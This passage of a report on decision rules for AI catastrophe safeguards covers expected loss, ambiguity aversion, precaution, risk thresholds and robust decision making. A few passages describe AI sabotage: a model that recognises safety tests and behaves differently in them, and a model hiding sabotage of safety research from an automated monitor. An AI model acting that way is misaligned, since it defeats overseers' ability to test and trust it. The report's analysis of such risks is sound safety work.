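A figure such as 0.37 percent looks like a measurement, even when a team got it by averaging three round numbers. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. Bayesians reply that words hide disagreement, since two experts may both call a threat "unlikely" when one means 10 percent and the other one in a million. Reporting the whole range alongside the break-even point avoids most of the false precision, at least for readers who see more than the headline figure.

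People can also manipulate probability estimates. A manager who doesn't want the safeguard and knows the break-even point can argue for a probability just below it, such as 0.09 percent. Critics can challenge a written estimate more easily than an unexplained refusal, but when disasters are rare, they may wait decades for outcomes to test it against.

Scenarios that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. Savage's method starts from a full list of possible states of the world and their outcomes, and nobody has such a list for AI. A Bayesian team can add an entry for "something else" and base its probability on how often similar teams have missed something important. But the team can't estimate the size of an unspecified harm or how far a particular safeguard would reduce it. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it only moves probability between entries already on the list. The extra entry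 does give the team a reason to value general safeguards, such as the ability to withdraw a model quickly, more than the listed threats alone would justify.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

The expected-loss rule gives strange results when a harm has no obvious limit. If the loss in the worked example were a thousand times larger, the break-even probability would fall from 0.1 percent to one in a million. If the loss included everyone who might ever live, almost any probability above zero would justify spending the $50 million.

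In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who claims to have magical powers and offers to repay Pascal for his wallet with extra days of happy life. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. He thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal can then expect 100 happy days on average in return for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a pub and replaces the magic with realistic guesses about how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future.

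Beckstead and Thomas call a general willingness to accept such bargains reckless, and other philosophers call it fanaticism. Tarsney (2026) applies the term "fanaticism" to losses as well as gains, so a fanatic would also make any finite sacrifice to avoid a tiny probability of a large enough loss.

The view can follow from a series of trades that each seem reasonable. Suppose you would always give up one-hundredth of your chance of winning a prize to make the prize ten times better. After a thousand such trades, a certain prize has become a one-in-23,000 chance of an unimaginably large one. Beckstead and Thomas's paradox is built from trades like these, so anyone who rejects the final gamble has to accept one of the paradox's other two unattractive results. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism have worse problems. One is that the ranking of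 our options could depend on events we can't affect. For instance, if extra happiness counts for less the more of it there has already been, we would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

Fanaticism also has problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the expected winnings are infinite, although every actual prize is finite. A player who maximises expected money would therefore hand back any prize, however large, and pay a fee to play again. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some arguments for fanaticism succeed only against the less plausible moderate views, while others raise equally serious problems for fanatics. Tarsney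 concludes that people can rationally take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, excluding only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

Savage's theorem gives Bayesians a way to refuse Pascal's mugger. Pawitan and Lee state it with a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can count as being. Bostrom's Pascal has no such limit, so he doesn't satisfy Savage's axioms, and a Pascal who did could keep his wallet. The drawback is that near the limit, a much larger catastrophe hardly counts as worse. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and a large enough one would make no difference in practice.

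A threat with a 1 percent chance of occurring is far more likely to occur than the mugger is to keep his promise. But the value of a safeguard depends on how much it changes that chance, and one test at one company might change it by less than one in a billion. At that scale, the team also has to consider whether the test could make catastrophe slightly more likely, for instance by delaying a model that would have helped prevent it. Without evidence that one effect is larger than the other, the vast size of the harm is no reason to run the test.

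## The case for defending against any severe threat with a plausible path

A team must average its range of probabilities into one number before Bayesians can calculate an expected loss. Many careful people refuse to do this even in simple bets. Supporters of the plausibility standard think a safety team may refuse too and still defend against a severe threat.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and its colour determines what each of four bets pays.

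| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4. They most often chose bets 1 and 4, the two whose chances of winning they knew (one in three for bet 1 and two in three for bet 4).

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 seems to think red is more probable than black, but if they also prefer bet 4 to bet 3, they seem to think "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more probable than red. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4, so the yellow column should not affect either choice.

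Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues informally, not in a controlled experiment, then showed them the conflict with Savage's axioms and let them think again. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu sided with the axioms. Others kept to their choices, including Savage, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls such behaviour ubiquitous in the real world. A Bayesian can reply that thoughtful people may persist in a mistake. Ellsberg granted that the reasoning behind these choices was not "uniquely compelling", but he thought the same of the arguments against them.

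His explanation was that people consider how good their information is, as well as how likely each outcome seems. He called a situation ambiguous if the information about it is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. If one expert puts a threat's probability at 0.01 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, their team faces ambiguity, however much the experts have read. People will accept somewhat worse odds to avoid ambiguity. Many would still bet on red after someone removed one red ball from the urn, but they would switch if the odds got bad enough.

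Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. A person scores each option as follows and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value on any reasonable estimate)

Here ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose the $100 prize is worth 6 units, the best estimate is that all three colours are equally likely, and ρ is one quarter. Bet 2 has an expected value of 2 on the best estimate but 0 if the urn contains no black balls, so it scores 0.5. Bets 1, 3 and 4 score 2, 2.5 and 4, which matches the usual choices. If a few sample draws raised ρ to three quarters, bet 2 would score 1.5 and bet 3 would score 3.5. The person would still prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, but by smaller margins.

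### Rules that need no best estimate

Under maximin, a team finds the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, it chooses the option *a* with the largest value of

min over *s* of u(*a*, *s*)

where *s* is a possible state of the world and u(*a*, *s*) is the value of the result if the team chooses *a* and the state is *s*. The rule uses no probabilities at all.

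Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, applied the same caution to expected values. Their team has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. It calculates each option's expected value under every distribution P in the set, and chooses the option with the largest value of

min over P in C of E_P[u(*a*)]

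Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms about preferences. They weakened the axiom corresponding to the sure-thing principle and added one called uncertainty aversion, which holds that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. Tossing a coin to decide gives you a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn, so it protects you against an unlucky mix. A Bayesian would see no benefit in the coin. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected value across the set.

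The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested giving some weight to the best case too:

α × (worst value) + (1 − α) × (best value)

The pessimism weight α lies between 0 and 1. A team can apply the formula to outcomes or, if it has a set of probabilities, to expected values.

Under minimax regret, a team compares each choice with the best one it could have made, given how things turned out:

regret(*a*, *s*) = (best value available in *s*) − u(*a*, *s*)

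It then chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. If it has a range of probabilities, it can calculate the regret at each one from the expected values.

### The $50 million safeguard again

These rules lead to different decisions about the safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss. The experts estimate that chance at 0.01 to 1 percent a year. The costs below are in millions of dollars.

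| | Expected cost at 0.01% | Expected cost at 1% | Cost if the catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| With the safeguard | 55 | 550 | 100,050 |

A team using maxmin expected utility buys the safeguard, because its worst expected cost is $550 million with it and $1,000 million without it. Minimax regret leads to the same decision. If the probability is really 0.01 percent, buying the safeguard was a $45 million mistake. If it is 1 percent, declining it was a $450 million mistake. Under Hurwicz's rule, the team buys the safeguard if

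550α + 55(1 − α) < 1,000α + 10(1 − α)

which is true whenever α is greater than 1/11. Only a strong optimist would decline.

In this example, each of these rules amounts to choosing one probability from the range and comparing it with the break-even point of 0.1 percent. Maxmin expected utility uses the top of the range, minimax regret uses the midpoint, and Hurwicz's rule uses a point that depends on α. The chosen number differs from a Bayesian's probability because the team might use a different one for its next decision. Under maxmin expected utility, the team would judge this safeguard as if the probability were 1 percent, but an investment that paid off only after a catastrophe as if the probability were 0.01 percent.

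Plain maximin leads to the opposite decision. The safeguard makes the catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the catastrophe is the worst outcome either way. Buying the safeguard adds $50 million to the loss in that outcome, so a team following maximin declines. It would still decline if the safeguard cost one dollar and stopped 99 percent of attacks.

People who urge developers to "plan for the worst case" rarely say whether they mean the worst outcome or the worst reasonable probability. Planning for the worst outcome rules out every safeguard that takes resources and might fail. Planning for the worst reasonable probability supports such safeguards, but somebody has to decide which probabilities are reasonable.

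The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example with the same structure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, fail, or be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as 5, the worst possible loss is 17 with treatment and 12 without it, so not treating the lake is the better choice under maximin. The greatest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so treatment is the better choice under minimax regret. Hansson considers maximin's answer the precautionary one, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

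A developer could use minimax regret this way without estimating any probabilities. Buying an unnecessary safeguard would waste $50 million, while skipping one that would have worked would cost $99.95 billion, so the developer should buy it. But by the same reasoning, it should buy the safeguard at any price below $50 billion a year, and few companies could afford anything near that for even one threat.

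The choice under maxmin expected utility also depends on how much the team trusts the safeguard. If the safeguard might not work at all, its worst expected cost rises to $1,050 million and the team declines it. The team will buy it only if confident that it would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one-twentieth. Ellsberg noticed that his own rule similarly tends to favour familiar practices over innovations, "even perhaps at high risk", because the effects of an innovation are harder to judge. A developer that dislikes ambiguity may therefore keep its usual release process and reject an untried safeguard.

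### Conditions for acting without a probability

Results like these are one reason philosophers who defend precaution usually attach conditions to it. David Resnik's principle is the closest to a plausibility standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik holds that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious, and that a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable. Reasonable measures are, among other things, effective, affordable and in proportion to the threat. The principle therefore covers many threats, but people must judge how much to spend on them.

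Stephen Gardiner begins with maximin and restricts it, using conditions suggested by the political philosopher John Rawls. People should follow maximin only if all four conditions hold:

- They cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
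- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. The $50 million safeguard fails this test because the catastrophe could still happen, so Gardiner's principle does not support buying it. The principle might support withholding the model, but only if that would prevent the catastrophe and the developer cared little about the good the model could have done. Withholding the model would not prevent the catastrophe if a competitor released a similar one.

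In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions leave only easy decisions. Many decision rules recommend a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so such cases give little guidance about what to do when a precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches our intuitions about the central environmental cases.

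In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), the philosopher Henry Shue offers a test for acting on climate change that can also support imperfect safeguards. He argues that people must act promptly and vigorously when the possible losses are massive, the likelihood passes a threshold, and prevention would not cost too much. The likelihood passes the threshold if scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and can see the conditions for it accumulating. Shue says people should then keep reducing the danger until doing more becomes too expensive or they find compelling evidence that the probability is low.

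Shue calls the threshold the "anti-paranoia requirement". It is stricter than requiring a plausible path, because someone must also observe that the conditions for the harm are developing. The threat of a novice obtaining a biological weapon might meet it if tests show that each new model helps more with the steps than the last one. Sabotage by an AI system is harder to judge. Developers can test models for deceptive behaviour but can't fully explain how a model produces it, so critics may deny that anyone understands the mechanism well enough to meet the requirement.

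Shue won't wait for a probability because the last chance to prevent a disaster may pass long before the disaster begins. In 2007 the United Nations' climate panel did not consider the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet likely in the twenty-first century. Shue cites 2014 research that found the collapse already irreversible, although it would probably take two or three centuries. Releasing an open-weight model can also end the developer's last chance to prevent harm that may come years later.

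The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols thinks the principle should leave out the cost of prevention, and that people should consider cost when they decide how to act. Her version would make it easier for a developer to accept that a threat qualifies before settling the budget. Shue includes cost because his test is meant to show when action is required, and nobody can establish that without knowing roughly how much the action would cost.

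Sunstein objected that precautions can themselves create risks serious enough to trigger the precautionary principle. Steel answers by requiring precautions to be proportional, which involves consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

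If a model might help both terrorists and vaccine researchers, a rule against any action with a plausible path to mass deaths forbids both releasing it and withholding it. The developer could instead require stronger evidence of danger, such as experiments in which novices got much further with the model's help. If only the danger of release meets that standard, the rule no longer forbids withholding the model, and the developer can follow it. Under the efficiency requirement, the developer should still choose a less burdensome measure, such as blocking certain requests, if that would also be adequate.

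### Attackers who adapt

A criminal, unlike an asteroid, may respond to a defence by changing methods. The past frequency of each method can then mislead the people choosing the defences.

Suppose that 90 of the last 100 people who tried to misuse a model asked openly for dangerous help, and the other ten disguised their requests. With no new defences, 80 percent of attempts by either method succeed. The developer has the resources to reduce the success rate either to 20 percent for open requests alone or to 50 percent for both methods.

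| Defence | Successes per 100 attempts if attackers keep their methods | Successes if all attackers disguise their requests |
|---|---|---|
| Against open requests only | 26 | 80 |
| Against both methods | 50 | 50 |

A team that relied on the past 100 cases would defend only against open requests. If the attackers noticed and switched, about three times as many would succeed as the team expected.

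Security engineers often plan for what an attacker could do. Cipher designers, for instance, assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key, a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. They therefore don't need to estimate how likely the design is to leak.

Worst-case reasoning is also easier to justify when there is an opponent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used minimax, the counterpart of maximin for losses, to analyse two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player in such a game has good reason to prepare for the other's most damaging move. Few real attackers behave exactly like these players. A fraudster wants money rather than the greatest possible damage, and every attacker has limited skill and patience. Engineers therefore have to specify whom they are defending against, such as a lone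 novice or a foreign intelligence service, because an unspecified attacker could do almost anything.

The fact that attackers adapt is a stronger objection to using past frequencies than to using degrees of belief. Ellsberg listed an unfamiliar opponent's tactics among the things likely to seem ambiguous, but a Bayesian can still estimate how attackers would respond to each defence. If the attackers in the example either all switch or none do, the developer should defend against both methods when it thinks the chance of a switch is above 44 percent. The developer still has to estimate that chance, and attacks made before the defence existed provide little evidence about it.

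Sabotage by an AI system could raise the same difficulty. If a model can recognise safety tests and behaves differently in them, even a long record of good results is weak evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

### Changes of plan, overspending and the choice of range

People who reason from the worst case may abandon their own plans. Suppose a player in Ellsberg's game will learn, before betting, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the player wins $100. If it isn't, the player must bet on red or black. Before the draw, a player who follows maxmin expected utility plans to bet on black, because that plan is equivalent to bet 4 and has a two-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains. But once the player learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance that it is red is between one in three and certainty, while the chance that it is black could be zero. The player now switches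 to red, ending up with bet 3, which looked worse before the draw.

Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. A player who foresaw it would prefer not to learn whether the ball was yellow, and might even pay not to find out. A safety team that reasoned this way could have a motive to avoid relevant information even when it was free.

The player could avoid the problem by committing to the original plan, just as a developer might publish in advance what it will do if a model fails a test. This commitment preserves the better plan, but the developer may have to carry out a decision it no longer agrees with. A player who can't make a binding commitment could at least predict the later choice and plan around it, though this is the same player who would accept a loss to stay ignorant.

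Critics also consider these rules too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options, one worth either 7 or 6 and the other worth either 15 or 5. Under maximin, people should choose the first, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of being worth 15. Maxmin expected utility avoids this mistake when the probabilities are known, but a team can still overspend when they aren't. Suppose it gives 99 percent of the weight to a catastrophe probability of 0.01 percent, and keeps a probability of 1 percent in its range only because it can't rule it out. On average, the safeguard then prevents about $10 million of losses a year at a cost of $50 million. Under the rule, the team would still buy it, and would spend $5 billion a year if it faced a hundred such threats.

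A team can reduce the overspending by using Ellsberg's rule, which gives some weight, ρ, to the team's best estimate. The team would still be very cautious. With a best estimate of 0.02 percent and a worst reasonable estimate of 1 percent, it would decline the safeguard only if ρ were above about 0.92. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to worst cases while still considering other outcomes. It argues that risk aversion is a better basis for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion. If that is right, people may have reason to be cautious about a catastrophe even when they know its probability.

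How the team sets its range of probabilities is a more serious difficulty. In the worked example, only the highest estimate matters under maxmin expected utility. If that estimate is 0.09 percent, the team declines the safeguard. If it is 1 percent, the team would pay up to $500 million a year, and adding one expert who estimates 10 percent would raise that limit to $5 billion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem can't determine which experts to include, because it derives the set of probabilities from a person's existing preferences.

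Ellsberg thought people could often judge the worst reasonable expectation more confidently than they could make a single best guess, which might change with their mood. He was right about the urn, where everyone knows that between 0 and 60 of the balls are black. Experts on AI sabotage have no such limits to start from. Supporters of the plausibility standard can do without a range by using Shue's test, which relies on evidence about the mechanism instead, but they then have to decide how weak that evidence can be. A developer using Shue's test could also conclude that it must act on a hundred threats and still not know which to deal with first.

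## The case for admitting threats by plausibility and ranking them by probability

A developer with a hundred plausible threats has to put them in some order, and rough probabilities may be enough for that. Under the mixed position, a team uses plausibility to decide whether to examine a threat, and estimates of likelihood to decide how many resources to give it and when to stop. Touzet and colleagues argue that both are needed, because estimates alone can't cover the full range of risks and scenarios alone can't help anyone weigh one safeguard against another. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments using AI take a similar approach by sorting risks into tiers, making some controls conditional and continuing to revise them, because sound policy can't depend on a single forecast of AI progress.

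### From a list of scenarios to a review date

A team could put the mixed position into practice in five steps:

1. The team lists scenarios, drawing on incident reports, published catalogues of risks and interviews with experts. Nobody has to supply a probability yet.
2. It looks for a causal path in each scenario and sets aside those without one. It records its reasons, so that anyone who later finds a missing step can reopen the question.
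3. It gives each remaining threat a broad band for likelihood and another for severity. The British government does this in its National Risk Register, which compares dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.
4. It chooses safeguards whose cost is in proportion to the likelihood, the severity and the strength of the evidence.
5. It sets a date for reviewing each threat and names events that would bring the review forward, such as a new model passing a test that earlier models failed.

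AI-assisted fraud would get a high likelihood rating and its own safeguards because many cases exist. The novice seeking a biological weapon might get a low likelihood rating and a very high severity rating, which could justify filters on dangerous requests and tests of how much the model helps. Estimates for sabotage by an AI system might span several likelihood bands. The team should record the full range, because picking the middle band would hide the disagreement.

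### Using risk to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a developer could use weak probability estimates without relying on them entirely. It distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that releasing a model not raise the chance of a certain harm by more than a given number of percentage points.

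Risk thresholds are defined in terms of harm, so a developer can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons and hold both to the same standard. If it sets capability thresholds without considering risk, it may accidentally tolerate far more danger in one area than in another. But capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates, because there is little incident data to base those estimates on.

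Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to first set a risk threshold, then trace the paths from capabilities to harm and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would cross that threshold. This level becomes the capability threshold, which companies should mainly rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will accept an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points in the annual chance of a successful biological attack. It expects ten people a year to try to use its model for such an attack and thinks its safeguards will stop 99 percent of them. On average, one person gets through every ten years, so the developer can let the model raise that person's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a hundred people try each year, that capability threshold allows ten times the intended risk.

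Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than determine them, because the inputs are so uncertain. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too loose if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Crossing a risk threshold could also lead to a milder response than a ban, such as a report to the board or an extra round of testing.

They also describe a common rule for deciding when to stop adding safeguards. Many industries, including nuclear power, set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the limits, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a risk is below the lower limit, the operator need not reduce it further.

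In 2026, developers mostly follow the last step of this advice without the first, relying on capability thresholds but rarely saying how much risk those thresholds allow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the published thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out the safety margins that European guidance calls for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 16 percent on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company had not stated the maximum risk it would accept. For cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative set of thresholds and recommended combining capability tests with studies of attackers and likely damage.

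Researchers have begun to do what Koessler and colleagues proposed. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which aimed to produce common thresholds, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) derived the capability thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm. They based the threshold for models that automate AI research on the observed rate of AI progress instead.

### Asking about likelihood last

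Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, tests a plan before considering probability. Analysts use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, identify what the futures in which it fails have in common, and then ask whether those futures are likely enough to justify changing the plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis "backward", because planners usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the best plan for it. Analysts using the method prefer a plan that does reasonably well in many futures to one that is ideal for a single forecast.

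Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles. Strengthening a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise during its next upgrade would add 1 percent to the upgrade's cost. Nobody had a reliable probability for rapid melting of the polar ice, so the researchers tested 500 combinations of assumptions. Strengthening the terminal paid for itself in 173 of them. In 109 of those, the sea rose quickly (roughly two metres by 2100), the terminal stayed in use for more than 50 years, and short-term swings in sea level grew significantly.

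The researchers calculated that the investment would be justified only if these three conditions had at least a 7 percent chance of occurring together. They looked at the evidence on likelihood only after setting that threshold. Two sets of projections gave the condition on sea-level rise a probability of 14 to 16 percent, so the other two conditions would each need a probability of about two-thirds (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.16 ≈ 0.07). The port had never kept a terminal for that long, and such large swings were at the high end of the scientific evidence. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably decline the investment. A conventional analysis with a probability for every input led to the same recommendation, but it didn't separate the well-supported inputs from the guesses.

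A developer could examine sabotage by its own model in a similar way. Suppose the model does safety research and an automated monitor checks its work. For $20 million a year, the company could pay people to repeat some of the research, which would catch half of any sabotage that the monitor missed. Nobody knows how good the monitor is or how much damage undetected sabotage would do, so the team tries nine combinations. For each one, it calculates how high the annual probability of attempted sabotage would have to be for the extra checks to pay for themselves:

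$20 million ÷ (share the monitor misses × 0.5 × loss)

| Share of sabotage the monitor catches | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 99% | Never | 40% | 4% |

The team has not yet needed to estimate how likely sabotage is. It has learned that the break-even probability is fifty times higher with the best monitor than with the worst. The team can test the monitor by asking colleagues to plant errors in the research and counting how many the monitor catches, although a capable model might hide its sabotage better than the colleagues hide their errors. If the monitor catches 90 percent and the loss would be $10 billion, people who put the chance of sabotage at 5 percent and at 50 percent can agree to buy the checks, but someone who puts it at 1 percent would still refuse.

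The method can also expose a hidden assumption in a forecast. In 2007 the US Congress debated and then renewed a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Two government agencies had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions, including the likelihood of a large attack, and found that the law would save taxpayers money over a wide range of them. According to Lempert and colleagues, the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

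*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for frontier AI, but Ziosi and colleagues describe its suitability there as largely untested. The port's analysts could calculate how higher seas would affect flooding and repair costs, but AI developers have no comparable model of how a new capability would affect society. A computer also can't test a plan against a kind of failure that nobody has included.

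### Matching the cost of a safeguard to the evidence

Some safeguards work against many threats at once, so a developer can justify them without knowing much about any one threat. Suppose a developer is worried about 20 threats, each of which would cost it $1 billion. For $2 million a year, it could run an incident-reporting system that reduced the chance of each by a tenth. The system would pay for itself if the 20 annual probabilities added up to 2 percent, an average of 0.1 percent each. A $50 million safeguard that halved the chance of only one threat would pay for itself only if that threat had a probability of at least 10 percent, and the developer would have to know which threat was that likely.

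Monitoring and incident reports also produce evidence for the next review. Lempert and colleagues describe a water agency in Southern California whose long-term plan missed its cost target in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. RAND then tested a version that began with the same investments but added a check every five years and called for further action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This version missed the target in about 30 futures.

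When a probability rests on a few guesses, even Bayesians have reason to prefer safeguards that are easy to expand or cancel, because new evidence may change the estimate. In a staged release, for example, the developer first gives a model to a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong.

This reasoning is weaker when waiting is dangerous. Water shortages develop over years, but a biological attack may come without useful warning. Staged release also stops working once a developer has published a model's weights. Before taking a step it can't reverse, a developer may have to either pay for an expensive safeguard on weak evidence or decide not to go ahead.

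Cheap measures also need upkeep. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and specialist staff, monitoring declines into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, governments and infrastructure operators would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios, which they could do even if they disagreed about how likely the scenarios are. They would still have to choose what triggers a response, and Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility while missed warnings let harm build up.

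### Objections to the tiers

Anyone who doubts that credible probabilities exist for AI catastrophes, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will object that the mixed position still needs them to rank threats. Sorting threats into broad bands requires less precision than giving exact figures, and comparing a threat with a break-even point may require even less. But if estimates for sabotage range from one in a million to one in ten, the threat could belong in almost any band. The team then has to either average the estimates, as Bayesians would, or plan for the highest, as supporters of maxmin expected utility would.

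Robust decision making has this problem too. To reach the 7 percent figure for the port, Sriver and colleagues gave equal weight to all the futures that met the three conditions, and did the same for those that didn't. They acknowledge that the figure would be higher if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the others. The mixed position reduces the number of decisions that depend on poorly supported probabilities, but some still do.

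A second danger is that threats will stay in the lowest tier indefinitely. OpenAI, for example, promises to develop threat models and tests for its Research Categories, but that doesn't commit it to defending against those threats. The developer also saves money while the research remains inconclusive. It could remove this incentive by committing to add safeguards unless the research shows by the review date that the risk is below a stated level. But if research on fifty threats were inconclusive, this rule would bring back the overspending that the tiers were meant to prevent. A developer that writes its own policy can also postpone the date.

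No principle fixes the boundaries between tiers either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the risks that regulators accept for accidents killing 1,000 people. British regulators accept a chance of one in a million a year when companies transport dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office accepts only one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The right limit also depends on how threats are grouped. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer that divides one threat into several therefore has to lower the limit for each.

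An arbitrary boundary may still be better than none if the developer sets it before seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues write that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates instead, so Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack. They also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits. If safeguards increase gradually from tier to tier, a threat just below a boundary will be defended almost as well as one just above it.

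## How reliable the available probabilities are

Risk tiers, break-even points and worst reasonable estimates all require numbers, even if only rough ones. For AI catastrophes, these come mainly from risk models, which combine estimates of many small steps, and from forecasters who judge the outcome directly. Most published attempts stop before producing a risk estimate. They measure what an AI system can do, but not how likely or how large the resulting harm would be, as Touzet and colleagues point out.

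### How to build a risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware aimed at small businesses, in which criminals copy a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

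The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. They list types of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable states), types of target and methods of attack, which give hundreds of combinations. They drop unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and those where they expect AI to make little difference. They also favour attacks that have been common in the past.

Next they split each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate:

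expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The analysts split the probability of success further, using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker goals, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the attacker has got that far. Smaller steps are easier to judge and test, but an expert who judges a whole stage at once may allow for routes that nobody has written down.

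The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI. For small-business ransomware, the analysts assumed ten criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to roughly $102 million a year. Even these inputs are uncertain. One security company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025, while another put it at $2.73 million for 2024. A specialist then reviews the baseline. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

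To account for AI, the analysts needed a measure of what an AI system can do. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.

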